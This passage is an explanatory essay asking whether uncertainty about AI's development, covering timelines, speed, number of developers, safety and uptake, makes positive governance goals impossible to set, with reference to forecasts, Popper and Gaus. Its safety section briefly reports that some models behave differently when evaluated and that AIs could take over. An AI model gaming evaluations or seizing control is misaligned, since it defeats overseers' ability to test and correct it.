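# Is AI's course too uncertain for us to set positive goals for it?

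## What does the objection say, and what is a positive objective?

AI governance is the study of the norms, policies and institutions that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. Most work in the field is about harms such as accidents, misuse, the concentration of power and, in the extreme case, human extinction. A smaller group of researchers study what a good outcome would be and which institutions could bring it about. They try to set *positive objectives* for AI. A positive objective is a state to bring about or a direction to pursue, rather than a harm to avoid. For example, freeing people from jobs they hate is a positive objective. Preventing a catastrophe is also a good objective, but it isn't positive in this sense.

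An obvious objection to this work is that it seems premature to say where AI development ought to lead when the *AI pathway* is so uncertain. The pathway covers which kinds of AI system will come next, how fast they will come, who will build them and what effects they will have, and nobody knows any of these things. Even people who favour positive objectives can grant that this uncertainty makes such objectives very hard to set, but they dispute how much follows from that.

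### AI ideal governance

Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, a research agenda from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, split the field into three clusters. The technical landscape covers what AI can do and what limits it. AI politics covers how firms, governments and publics compete and cooperate over it. *AI ideal governance*, the positive part of the field, covers what people might build together if they could cooperate well enough.

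The term "ideal governance" now covers the study of which institutions and norms ought to govern AI in future, rather than those that govern it today. When studying private AI laboratories, an ordinary governance researcher might begin with current regulation and the laboratories' incentives. A researcher in ideal governance would ask what a laboratory committed to safety would write into its constitution.

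Dafoe justified the work by arguing that people steer better once they have said what they want, and that rivals cooperate more readily when they share an attractive picture of what cooperation would bring. He also suggested that if AI will make some people enormously rich, it may be possible to get everyone to commit now to sharing the wealth, because nobody yet knows who those people will be. Later, the winners would know who they were and would have more to lose by agreeing. If so, uncertainty about AI's course would make this objective easier to reach. Dafoe called ideal governance the least developed of his clusters, however.

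In 2022 the discussion widened to what system of government a company, charity or country should choose if it could start from scratch. Part of the motive was practical. Several organisations had found ordinary shareholder control unsuitable because their work could affect all of society, but they were too young and had to move too fast for anything like a national constitution. An AI company is the natural example. One idea discussed was sortition, or choosing decision-makers by lot. For example, a country could pick 1,000 citizens at random, pay them to study the candidates for several months and let them elect the president.

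Sortition also shows why an ideal need not be a utopia, if a utopia is a positive blueprint for the institutions of the far future. It is appealing because most voters are busy and don't study the candidates, and a country could try it next year. But it still rests on a view of what institutions ought to look like, so it belongs to ideal governance.

People also object that ideals are dangerous (Karl Popper thought utopianism led to violence) or that distant visions are disheartening. These objections are mostly separate from the one about uncertainty, though people will probably find a vision less inspiring if they have no idea whether it can come true. The field's open research questions range from the historical (why did an attempt to build a given utopia fail?) to the practical (which strategies would lead to a given AI scenario?). Two of them directly concern uncertainty: whether designing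 ideals for AI takes technical knowledge of AI, and how such ideals can be useful when the long-term effects of present actions are so hard to foresee.

### Which work should machines do?

The World Economic Forum's *Positive AI Economic Futures* (2021) is an attempt to set positive objectives. Its organisers drew on workshops and interviews with more than 150 people, including economists, AI researchers and science-fiction writers. In the workshops, they asked what a positive AI future could look like, which economic arrangements it would require and what people would have to overcome to reach it. Interviews with 14 economists followed, according to the Blavatnik School of Government at Oxford.

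The AI researcher Stuart Russell and the economist Daniel Susskind led a project in which participants imagined a world where AI can do most of what people now call work. They knew how uncertain the path to such a world was. In the expert survey they cited, some forecasts had machines outperforming people at every task much sooner than the median date, and others much later or never. Russell and Susskind took the mere possibility as a reason to start discussing goals. *6 positive AI visions for the future of work* (Russell and Susskind, 2021) describes the participants' visions: shared prosperity, companies that develop AI for the public benefit, flexible labour markets, AI that raises the demand for workers, more fulfilling jobs, and a life of meaningful unpaid activity. Russell and Susskind don't claim that any of these is clearly achievable or clearly desirable, and they point out that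 some of them conflict.

The last two visions clash most clearly. In the "fulfilling jobs" vision, machines take over the unsafe and boring tasks while people move into work with more human contact. In the vision of "civic empowerment and human flourishing", people have much less need to work, a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) covers their basic needs, and they find purpose in things like volunteering and exploration. Taken to its end, this second vision means automating all work, while the first means automating only the work people dislike. Catenacci (2022), in *Positive AI Economic Futures*, a summary of the Forum's report, gives policies and dangers for each vision, and those for these two hardly overlap.

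| | Automate all work | Automate only the work people dislike |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What people do | Unpaid activity of their own choosing | Safer, more enjoyable jobs |
| Where income comes from | Universal basic income | Mainly wages |
| Policies | Basic income, perhaps with conditions such as education; help for people to contribute to their communities | Stronger unions, workers on company boards, protection from exploitation by AI systems |
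| Main danger | Life without work feels meaningless to some, and meaningful activities go to a few | AI makes jobs worse through surveillance and aggressive targets |

Developers would also get different instructions. Someone who wants people to keep the good jobs has reason to build AI that works alongside people, and perhaps to support a tax that slows automation, while someone who wants nobody to need a job would rather speed automation up. But some measures serve both aims. Russell and Susskind concluded that either future would require a radical redirection of education and science, and a fair distribution of the gains from automation.

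The participants disagreed about work. One group welcomed freedom from it, while the other regarded a basic income as an admission of failure, because it presupposes that most people will have nothing of economic value to offer. Both groups were imagining a world with very capable machines, so at least part of their disagreement was about what is worth wanting, and a perfect forecast of AI would not have settled that part. But the disagreement also depended on a prediction by people in the second group that customers would still want human therapists, tutors and life coaches.

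### Destinations, waystations and directions

Both aims in the table are *end-state goals*, meaning that each describes a final condition for society to reach. Most people probably picture this kind of goal when they hear about positive visions of AI, and it looks the most exposed to surprises. But a positive objective can take other forms.

A *waystation* is an intermediate condition from which society can still reach many good futures. The philosopher William MacAskill, writing for the research organisation Forethought, calls his version "viatopia". In the case of work, a waystation might be a society where everyone has a secure income and a real say over how far automation goes, and where people have not yet decided whether to keep jobs.

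A *directional goal* is a choice of which way to move from where one stands, without a destination. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, worked out a method for finding such goals. Let *X* be the emphasis that somebody thinks governments should now put on economic equality, and let *Y* be the special circumstances of a world with superintelligence, meaning general AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive abilities. The task is to find a function *f*, which depends on *Y*, such that this person should put emphasis *f*(*X*) on equality in those circumstances. In the simplest case *f* adds a fixed amount:

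*f*(*X*) = *X* + *c*

An egalitarian and a libertarian start with very different values of *X*. If *c* is positive, both should put more emphasis on equality, and they can agree on that without agreeing where to stop. Bostrom and colleagues compare the result to a vector field, a map with an arrow at every point. The method is useful only if the arrows form some pattern. They concede that if every ideology required its own idiosyncratic adjustment, *f* would be no more than a lookup table.

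The equality case only illustrates the form of the argument. One direction they do endorse is giving extra weight to avoiding catastrophic failures of global coordination, such as a race in which developers abandon caution to be first. They mention gradually improving existing international institutions as one way to act on it, and favouring pathways on which a single actor gains enough of a lead to stabilise the world as another. People who agree on the direction could still disagree bitterly about which of these to pursue.

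A directional goal also depends on assumptions about the pathway. In *Y*, Bostrom and colleagues openly assume, without arguing for it, that cheap and generally intelligent machines can replace almost all human labour. Anyone who rejects this assumption has no reason yet to pursue the paper's directional goals.

### The argument in steps

Defenders of ideal governance hold that ideals can guide action because they supply positive objectives. The objectives can be loose to begin with ("aim for a society where nobody has to work"), and other people can fill in the laws and technical standards later. The objection is aimed at this claim. It can be put as follows:

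1. Setting a positive objective for AI is useful only if the objective helps people decide what to do now.
2. It helps them decide only if they can tell which actions would bring the objective closer.
3. They can tell that only if they can predict the AI pathway reasonably well.
4. Nobody can predict the AI pathway reasonably well.
5. Therefore nobody can usefully set a positive objective for AI now.

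**"We cannot predict the path" (4) does not by itself imply "we cannot choose the goal" (5).** To get from one to the other, the objection needs premise 3 to make a forecast a condition of acting on a goal, and premise 1 to rule out any other use for a goal.

Premise 3 has some merit, because the best first step towards a goal can depend on the pathway AI takes. Suppose a minister wants to automate all work. If machines that can do everything are ten years away, she should probably start building a basic income now. If AI learns to do office work but then stops improving, she needs a scheme that still leaves people willing to train as plumbers. And if two companies end up owning all the machines, her first job may be to make sure that the state can tax those companies.

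The pathway could also change what a goal means. An educated courtier asked a thousand years ago to design good institutions for today would have assumed a divinely ordained monarch and would hardly have thought of teaching every peasant to read. Present-day goals may contain similar assumptions. For example, if some future machines have interests of their own, it isn't clear whether the goal "nobody has to work" covers them.

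However, the conclusion as written is very strong. A more plausible claim is that positive objectives are difficult to set and that any detailed model of AI's future will be at least a little wrong. To conclude from this that we shouldn't try to set them, someone would also have to argue that the people doing this work would do more good elsewhere, for instance in applied AI policy.

### Three replies

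One reply is that a broad goal may rest on few *technical claims*, meaning statements about how AI will work or develop that must be true for the goal to make sense. For example, "automate all work" makes sense only if machines can do all work, while "share the gains from automation widely" makes sense as long as there are gains and a risk that a few people keep them. If a goal rests on few technical claims, premise 3 overstates how much of the pathway anyone has to predict.

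Another reply is that people can choose a goal with several *routes* to it, each with its own actors, steps and technical claims. Engineers might reduce unpleasant work by building robots to do it. Unions might bargain for better conditions, or employers might have to pay so much for the worst jobs that they redesign them. Having several routes lowers the goal's *contingency*, which is how much its success depends on particular events turning out one way. Contingency is distinct from how much the goal relies on technical claims. A goal that rests on a single modest claim might still have only one route, which one hostile government could block, while a goal with five routes might need the same doubtful breakthrough for all of them.

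The remaining reply is to premise 1. Planning may be useful even if nobody carries out the plan, because planners find out what they want and why. Suppose the people of a country decide that a life without work would be best, then learn that machines cannot do all the work. They can't carry out the plan, but they have discovered that they value what leisure would have given them. They could look for ways to use whatever machines they have to spread those benefits more evenly, perhaps by reducing inequality.

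All three replies leave premise 4 unchallenged. But the first two work only to the extent that people can know as much about AI's course as a goal requires, so how uncertain that course is matters a good deal.

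## How uncertain is the course of AI development?

Someone can be fairly confident about one part of the AI pathway and clueless about another, but Premise 4 treats the pathway as one thing that people either can or cannot predict. At least six parts matter for choosing goals: when AI reaches a given level of ability, what kind of system gets there, how fast progress is around that time, how many developers share the lead, how hard it is to make the systems safe, and how quickly the rest of society adopts them.

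### Three views of the technology

Much of the disagreement about these questions comes from disagreement about what sort of technology AI is. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), which grew out of workshops with more than 300 people, describes three camps. People in the "mirage" camp think that today's systems have lasting limits and that investors and companies have inflated their importance. They compare AI to cryptocurrency. The "normal technology" camp compares it to electricity, which raised productivity only once factories reorganised around it, and expects AI's effects to spread over decades. The "autonomous power" camp thinks that current systems may lead, within years, to systems that far exceed human abilities and act for themselves. Its members are more likely to bring up biological evolution or pandemics.

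More data won't necessarily bring these camps together, because they disagree about which data count. Some people extrapolate from test scores, while others give more weight to failed deployments and slow adoption in hospitals or ministries. Still others think it would be a mistake to wait for direct evidence of the worst risks, since the harm might come first. The Federation of American Scientists cites the "evidence dilemma" from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in which AI's abilities change faster than anyone can study their effects on society, so governments must either act on weak evidence or risk acting too late.

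### When?

In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. The panel includes AI scientists, economists and "superforecasters", who have the best records of predicting world events. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that beats a 90th-percentile professional at at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost of human labour.

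According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance of it happening by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these medians gives very roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065.

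Some of this spread would remain even if we could identify the best expert. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the other half.

Other informed people expect big changes much sooner. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz put the chance of this in 2027 somewhat below 50% in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Later that month, Inc. Russia reported that Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, had raised his probability of AGI by 2028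 from 50% to 65%.

Some of this gap comes from definitions, since AI could replace AI researchers well before it outperforms professionals in every office job at a competitive price. The panel also answered before the surprises of the autumn, and Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows development. But these differences seem unlikely to explain a gap of more than twenty years.

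The date is also very sensitive to facts about the present. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, has a simple model of when a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones. It appears in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Let *U* be the factor by which AI speeds up the company's programming. The model assumes that *U* − 1 doubles every *d* months. If the speed-up is *U*₀ today and the company could do without human programmers at *U*₁, the wait in months is

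*t* = *d* × log₂[(*U*₁ − 1) / (*U*₀ − 1)]

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, used a speed-up of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of 5 months and a threshold of 20. With those figures, the wait is about 21 months, until May 2028. The average speed-up in a survey of Anthropic's staff was about 4, which would shorten the wait to 13 months. Kokotajlo also considered a figure of 1.04 from an experiment to be something like a lower bound, and that would lengthen the wait to 44 months, until spring 2030. So people could agree on the model, the growth rate and the threshold and still differ by two and a half years, because nobody knows how much AI helps programmers now.

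The date matters most for goals that need long preparation, such as a basic income. There is hardly time to set one up by 2028, and a scheme from the 2020s will probably be out of date by 2065.

### How good have the forecasts been?

It is too early to check forecasts for 2050, but many shorter-term forecasts can already be checked. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared his own and other people's predictions with what happened. Todd is on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, and his forecasts for the first two tests in the table below were higher than most panellists'.

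The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) does something similar for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. The table also includes "time horizons" from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. A model with an 80% time horizon of three hours succeeds 80% of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person three hours.

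| Quantity | Forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 32% at the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% at the end of 2025; 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming problems) | 23% at the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 (median expert on the panel) | 3.1 hours in May 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | $90 billion at the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
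| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 85% by mid-2025 (*AI 2027*) | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue in late 2025 | $18 billion (*AI 2027*) | about $20 billion |

Most of these forecasts were too low. The panel's forecast for time horizons was almost out of date before the survey closed. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, and METR published the new figure on May 8.

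Many of these mistakes share a cause. Progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster rate would last. Todd admits that his forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued, so his forecasts were too low on several tests at once. He had also treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a test as trivial, when it can take as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

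Mathematics produced the largest surprise. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem was about 2054. Murphy and colleagues reported a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. Todd gave such a solution a 7% chance by the end of 2027. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one of these problems, and in November the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude produced a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis. Inc. Russia reported that the proof had passed independent technical checks by November 27, though the institute that awards the prizes had not yet recognised it. One early success can't refute either forecast, even the 7% one, but it makes it hard to argue that AI only appears to be good at mathematics because of benchmarks.

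*AI 2027* at first missed in the other direction, predicting faster progress than occurred. Its forecasters graded it by comparing how fast each quantity had moved with the pace in the scenario. In early 2026 they put overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. In August, after they had dropped some older predictions, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put it at 70–90%. By November, Lifland and colleagues thought that AI's speedup of AI research was five months ahead of the scenario. The forecasters are grading their own work, though, and the results depend on some awkward choices. For example, time horizons had moved at either 1.04 or 0.66 times the predicted pace, depending on whether one compares them with a central run of the original model or with a graph that contained an error.

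Their expected dates have also moved back and forth. The dates moved later during 2025, but in April 2026 *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for replacing programmers had moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. Anyone who tied a goal to the group's latest date would have had to keep rescheduling it.

### What has been regular?

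Some measures have been much steadier than the forecasts about them. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index's growth sped up in 2024 and then stayed on the faster trend. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that growth at about 15 points a year. The group also found that a leading company's revenue had risen about tenfold for every 15 points.

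A steady index lets us predict roughly what the best model will score next year, but not how a model with that score will affect the world. The Federation of American Scientists gives the example that a model's good score on the law school entrance exam doesn't show that it can practise law. Someone who wants AI to do the work people dislike needs to know how well it can do actual jobs, such as practising law, cleaning or working night shifts, more than how well it does on the exam.

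### How fast?

AI progress could be fast after reaching a given point late, or slow after reaching it early. People who expect fast progress usually do so because AI may take over the work of improving AI. The best evidence on this comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers worked inside Anthropic from August to late October, studying unpublished results and interviewing staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

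This estimate is uncertain, and METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. The tests cover tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that the acceleration on the main index was 1.9 for Anthropic alone but only 1.4 when METR included every developer's models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of the estimate on trust.

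Still, the result surprised people who follow AI closely. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up this year by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3. Lifland and colleagues read METR's estimate as a speed-up by a factor of 1.7 from AI alone. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of that below 4%.

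Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses OpenAI's and Google's data on how their own staff use AI, and reaches a very different view. The longest tasks AI can handle in messy, real projects are much shorter than the benchmarks suggest. From June to October, the length of tasks OpenAI's systems could complete with 80% success also grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* or METR's trend implied. Naam had little comparable data from Anthropic, so the two findings may be compatible. Models could be improving twice as fast at tasks with clear answers while the rest of a project holds them back.

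The speed of AI progress affects waystations most. A society can put off deciding whether to keep jobs only if change is slow enough that it can still choose later. Fast progress would also leave less time for Dafoe's early commitment to share AI wealth.

### One agent or many services?

Much of the early strategic writing about advanced AI described a single agent with its own goals that would improve itself until it far surpassed its makers. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that this picture was based too closely on an idealised human mind. He expected many AI services instead, such as translation or engineering design, along with services that develop new services, and agents would be just one of the products. AI would still speed up AI research, perhaps enormously, but the improvement would happen across a whole research process rather than inside one machine.

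Then language models became central, and they don't fit either picture neatly. One model can do a wide range of tasks, like the single system, but companies sell it as a service, and users can connect it to tools and let it act as an agent for hours. Anthropic's researchers mostly use their models as assistants, as Drexler's account would suggest, although METR saw signs that the models would soon contribute more on their own.

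This changes which goals seem important. If one agent is going to run everything, the main question is what goals it should have. If there are thousands of services, it matters more who can afford them and who regulates them. Drexler also meant his model partly as advice, because he thought services would be easier to keep safe. To that extent, forecasters are predicting something that developers can choose.

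### Developers, safety and uptake

Forecasters have tended to expect fewer serious competitors than there turned out to be. *AI 2027* described one American company with a lead of three to nine months. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project put the real lead at zero to two months. The well-known 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* expected open-source models to fade, and *Situational Awareness: a two-year scorecard* (2026) marks this as the essay's clearest miss. The pattern could reverse if AI starts to speed up AI research and turns a small lead into a large one. Goals about sharing wealth depend heavily on how many competitors there are, because a state can tax two giant companies more easily than it can trace the gains from models that anyone can download.

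People disagree much more about safety. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher pursue the goals its developers intend. According to Zvi, the safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause. People in the "mirage" camp think such fears are overblown, and many in the "normal technology" camp worry more about people trusting unreliable systems. No track record can settle this because nobody has yet built the systems Christiano fears. Tests of today's models are of limited help because some models behave differently when they are being evaluated. If Christiano is right, nearly every positive objective has to wait for better safety methods, but if he is wrong, a long pause would needlessly delay AI's benefits.

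Social uptake has been easier to forecast, at least in the short run. Todd notes that most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. Most also correctly predicted that AI wouldn't have large effects on GDP or employment by now. Forecasters differ more about the long run. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, experts on average gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI will matter about as much as electricity, a 24% chance that it will matter as much as agriculture, and an 11% chance that it will be comparable to the rise of humans. The goal of automating only unpleasant work depends on uptake in particular kinds of work. For example, great progress in software will do little for cleaners if nobody builds a cheap robot that can clean.

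### Which of these uncertainties are deep?

A life insurer doesn't know when a customer will die, but actuaries agree well enough about death rates to set a price. Under *deep uncertainty*, people cannot agree on the probabilities, or on the model for calculating them.

Predicting next year's test scores looks more like the insurer's problem. Forecasters have made large mistakes, but they can see and correct them, as Todd did by the end of 2025. Predicting the number of leading developers and the extent of adoption over the next year or two is probably similar, since people can measure both and revise their forecasts.

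The date of AGI is deeply uncertain. Each forecaster can state a probability, but their medians are decades apart and they don't share a model. The speed of progress once AI does most AI research is also deeply uncertain. Lifland and colleagues could not confidently explain why their own model had failed to anticipate METR's result. Safety may be the clearest case of deep uncertainty, because the camps disagree about what the danger is. The kind of system that will matter in twenty years is deeply uncertain too, because it's hard to assign probabilities to designs nobody has thought of.

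Some of this uncertainty is about human decisions. Governments could slow AI development, which is why the AI Futures Project now forecasts only what would happen if everyone went as fast as technically possible. A goal that persuades people to slow down would also change when advanced AI arrives, which the goal's critics say we need to know first.

In *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, Drexler argues that we can be more confident about the long run than about next year. We don't know how, when or in what order advanced AI will arrive, or who will build it, but he expects it to vastly expand what people can design and make. Someone in the "mirage" camp would reject even that. But if Drexler is right, people can choose some broad goals without first settling when AGI will arrive.

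## Does not knowing the path make the goal unreliable?

Even if Drexler is right about the long run, someone who knows only the goal still has to choose a first step. According to premise 3 of the objection, she can't tell which steps bring the goal closer unless she can predict the AI pathway reasonably well. The best arguments for this premise come from philosophy and economics and are about social reform in general rather than AI. If they are right, a person who aims at a distant ideal may well make things worse, and may not notice.

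### Learning from mistakes

The philosopher Karl Popper attacked distant ideals in a lecture he wrote in 1940. The software blogger leontrolski (2022), in *Karl Popper on rewrites*, recommends the lecture to programmers who want to tear everything down and build something perfect. As Popper describes it, his opponents argue that a rational person acts for an end, so politicians should settle what the ideal society looks like before working out how to reach it. Popper calls this "utopian engineering". He prefers "piecemeal engineering", which looks for the worst evils and changes one institution at a time, such as health insurance or the courts, to reduce them.

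His main reason is that people learn more from small changes. Suppose a government introduces a basic income, a four-day week and a tax on automation in the same year, and unemployment then rises by two percentage points. The government can't tell which measure caused the rise, or whether two of them caused it together. Each measure can be in force or not, so three measures make eight combinations and ten make 1,024. If the government had introduced them one at a time, it would have a fair idea of what each one did, and it could repeal the one that failed.

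Popper expected his opponents to reply that engineers plan whole factories on paper. He answered that they can do this only because they have improved earlier machines bit by bit, making all kinds of mistakes along the way, and that nobody has comparable experience of building whole societies.

A large plan also makes it harder to hear about mistakes. Rebuilding a society inconveniences many people for a long time, so the planners have to ignore many complaints, and they will ignore the sound ones along with the rest. Unforeseen problems still pile up. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that Popper thought utopian planners would end up improvising, but with less information and more at stake.

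A plan for a whole society also takes decades, and over that time people change their minds about what an ideal society is. They may find that everything they have done so far has led away from what they now want. Popper adds, in a point almost identical to premise 3, that when an ideal is very distant, it is hard to say whether a given step went towards it or away from it.

Popper also had an argument for premise 4, that nobody can predict the pathway. What people know affects what they do, and nobody can predict what people will know in future, because anyone who could would know it already. So nobody can predict the future of society. This argument seems to fit AI well, since the AI pathway consists largely of discoveries that nobody has made yet. It rules out predicting AI's course in detail, but it still allows cautious bets on a trend. Nobody can describe the training methods of 2028,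 yet Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities has risen at a steady rate since 2024. Popper accepted that trends like this exist, but insisted that they depend on conditions and may stop when the conditions change.

In his case against ideals, Popper rejected attempts to redesign everything at once, not positive objectives in general. He allowed that a piecemeal reformer may have a blueprint of society in mind, and Econlib quotes a passage where he lets this reformer cherish ideals for society as a whole. In his 1948 essay *Utopia and Violence*, he even recommended giving everybody a minimum income as a direct way to end poverty. Basic income is also part of the World Economic Forum's vision of a life without work, so the same policy can be part of a blueprint or a remedy for a present evil, and Popper's argument counts against it only in the first case.

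His own method also depends on the pathway. Trial and error works if mistakes show up soon, do limited damage and are easy to put right, and Popper assumed all of this about reforms to single institutions. If AI develops slowly, a government can try out an automation tax in 2030 and correct it in 2035. If AI takes over most office work within five years, then taxes, schools and pensions will all change together whether or not anyone has a blueprint. And if Christiano's fears about AI takeover are justified, there may be no chance to learn from the first big mistake. (MacAskill, too, doubts that fixing one problem at a time would be enough during a fast transition.)

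Popper therefore gives people with a positive goal a good reason to pursue it in small, reversible steps for as long as events allow, but little reason to drop it. His remark about distance is a harder problem for them, because small steps don't help if they go in the wrong direction.

### When the way up leads down

Gerald Gaus, a political philosopher, turned the remark about distance into a model in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016). He pictures all possible societies as a landscape. The height of a point is how just that society is, and the distance between two points is how much their institutions differ. Gaus claims that people can judge nearby societies much better than distant ones, and that the landscape is rugged, with many peaks, so the way to the highest peak may lead downhill. Holbo (2016), in *More On Gaus' The Tyranny of the Ideal*, sums up the advice as climbing the mountain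 you are on, because you probably can't see the highest one from here.

Gaus (2018) gives a small example in a reply to his critics. A society has to decide how to supply public goods, how to supply private goods, how to distribute incomes and how to distribute jobs. It can leave each decision to the market, officials or a democratic vote, which makes 3⁴ = 81 possible societies. A socialist's ideal might be to let the market supply private goods and put everything else to a vote. Gaus arranges five of the societies in a row, as this socialist might see them, and suggests scores for four.

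| Society | Public goods | Private goods | Incomes | Jobs | Justice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One step away from the ideal | Officials | Market | Officials | Market | 60 |
| Today | Officials | Market | Market | Market | 50 |
| One step towards the ideal | Vote | Market | Market | Market | 40 |
| Two steps towards the ideal | Vote | Market | Officials | Market | Unknown |
| Ideal | Vote | Market | Vote | Vote | 100 |

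The step towards the ideal lowers the score because the market still makes some people very rich, and they could use their money to control the votes about public goods. The step away from the ideal gives officials control over incomes. A socialist who believes in self-government won't much like that, but it might share out incomes more fairly. So the socialist has to choose between a fairly certain improvement and a move towards a much less certain ideal. Gaus calls this "The Choice".

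How long it takes to make up for a temporary decline depends on how good the ideal turns out to be. Suppose that each step takes ten years and that the unknown society scores 30. Someone who takes the local improvement lives at 60 from the start. Someone who heads for the ideal lives at 40 for a decade, then at 30 for a decade, and then at 100. Over the first two decades she falls behind by a total of 20 + 30 = 50 points, but she then gains 40 points a decade, so she catches up about twelve and a half years after reaching the ideal. If the ideal scores only 70, catching up takes fifty years, and if it scores 55, she never catches up.

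The complexity researcher Scott Page argues in Cosmos + Taxis' *Symposium on Gerald Gaus's The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2018) that if people knew where the ideal was and how good it was, The Choice would involve only a temporary loss. The decision depends on the ideal's score, which is the figure people have the least evidence for. Gaus thinks that anyone who reached the fourth row would almost certainly change her mind about the fifth.

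The path to a good future with AI may well include a valley like this. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says most such visions describe where society ends up and skip the dangerous period before it gets there. In one vision, AI makes everyone so much richer that fighting over a bigger share is no longer worth the risk. But before the wealth arrives, countries and companies that expect it have a strong reason to scramble for position. A world halfway to abundance could therefore be more violent than today's, even if the vision is right about the end.

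Gaus's conclusion depends on how rugged the landscape is. He borrows a model from biology with two numbers, *N* and *K*. *N* is the number of parts (genes in the original, institutions here), and *K* is the number of other parts that affect how well each part works. If *K* = 0, every institution contributes separately, and the landscape has a single smooth peak. Making any institution more like the ideal then improves society, so The Choice never arises. If *K* = *N* − 1, every institution depends on all the others, and a single change can raise or lower the score by any amount. Gaus argues that as *N* and *K* grow, The Choice becomes practically certain.

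Real institutions surely affect one another. Gaus points to the fieldwork of Elinor and Vincent Ostrom, who found that changing a single rule can lead to very different results because the rules depend heavily on each other and on their surroundings. His critics Blain Neufeld and Lori Watson stress that the institutions in an ideal must be able to coexist. Gaus agrees, but answers that institutions that can coexist may still interact badly.

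Still, nobody has measured *K* for a whole society, and a very high value would undermine Gaus's own advice. On the most rugged landscape, the effects of a small reform are as unpredictable as those of a revolution, so a cautious reformer has no better guidance than a utopian. His advice works best on a moderately rugged landscape, where people can trust their judgement about the next step but not about steps much further ahead.

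AI also makes it doubtful that today's society will stay at 50 while people decide. Most people now live on wages. If machines learn to do most jobs, a society that keeps all its institutions unchanged could fall from 50 to 20, and the local peak at 60 could fall too. Gaus thinks people understand nearby societies better partly because social science developed by studying markets for goods and labour. That advantage will shrink if the labour market becomes unrecognisable. Staying close to today's institutions would then also carry the risks of an unfamiliar society.

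An ideal can also guide people without requiring any sacrifice. Gaus says an ideal theory gives significant guidance only if its followers must often pass up local improvements. But suppose two reforms would each raise the score to 60, and only one makes society more like the ideal. Someone who thinks the ideal might be right has a reason to choose that one, and she gives up nothing by doing so.

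Gaus doesn't want people to stop having ideals, either. In his "Open Society", different communities develop their own visions and hold each other to a shared public morality. He thinks a society with diverse views can see more of the landscape, though its members will disagree about what they are looking for. The Open Society is a positive objective, since it describes institutions to build and protect. It is much closer to a waystation than to an end state, which suggests his argument is strongest against detailed destinations.

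### When half an ideal is worse than none

Gaus's model doesn't explain why a step towards an ideal would lower the score. The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster gave a precise answer in *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956). Economic theory lists conditions that an economy must meet to work as well as possible. Lipsey and Lancaster proved that if an economy can't meet one of them, the best result still available will generally require breaking some of the others. So an economy that meets more of the conditions can be worse than one that meets fewer.

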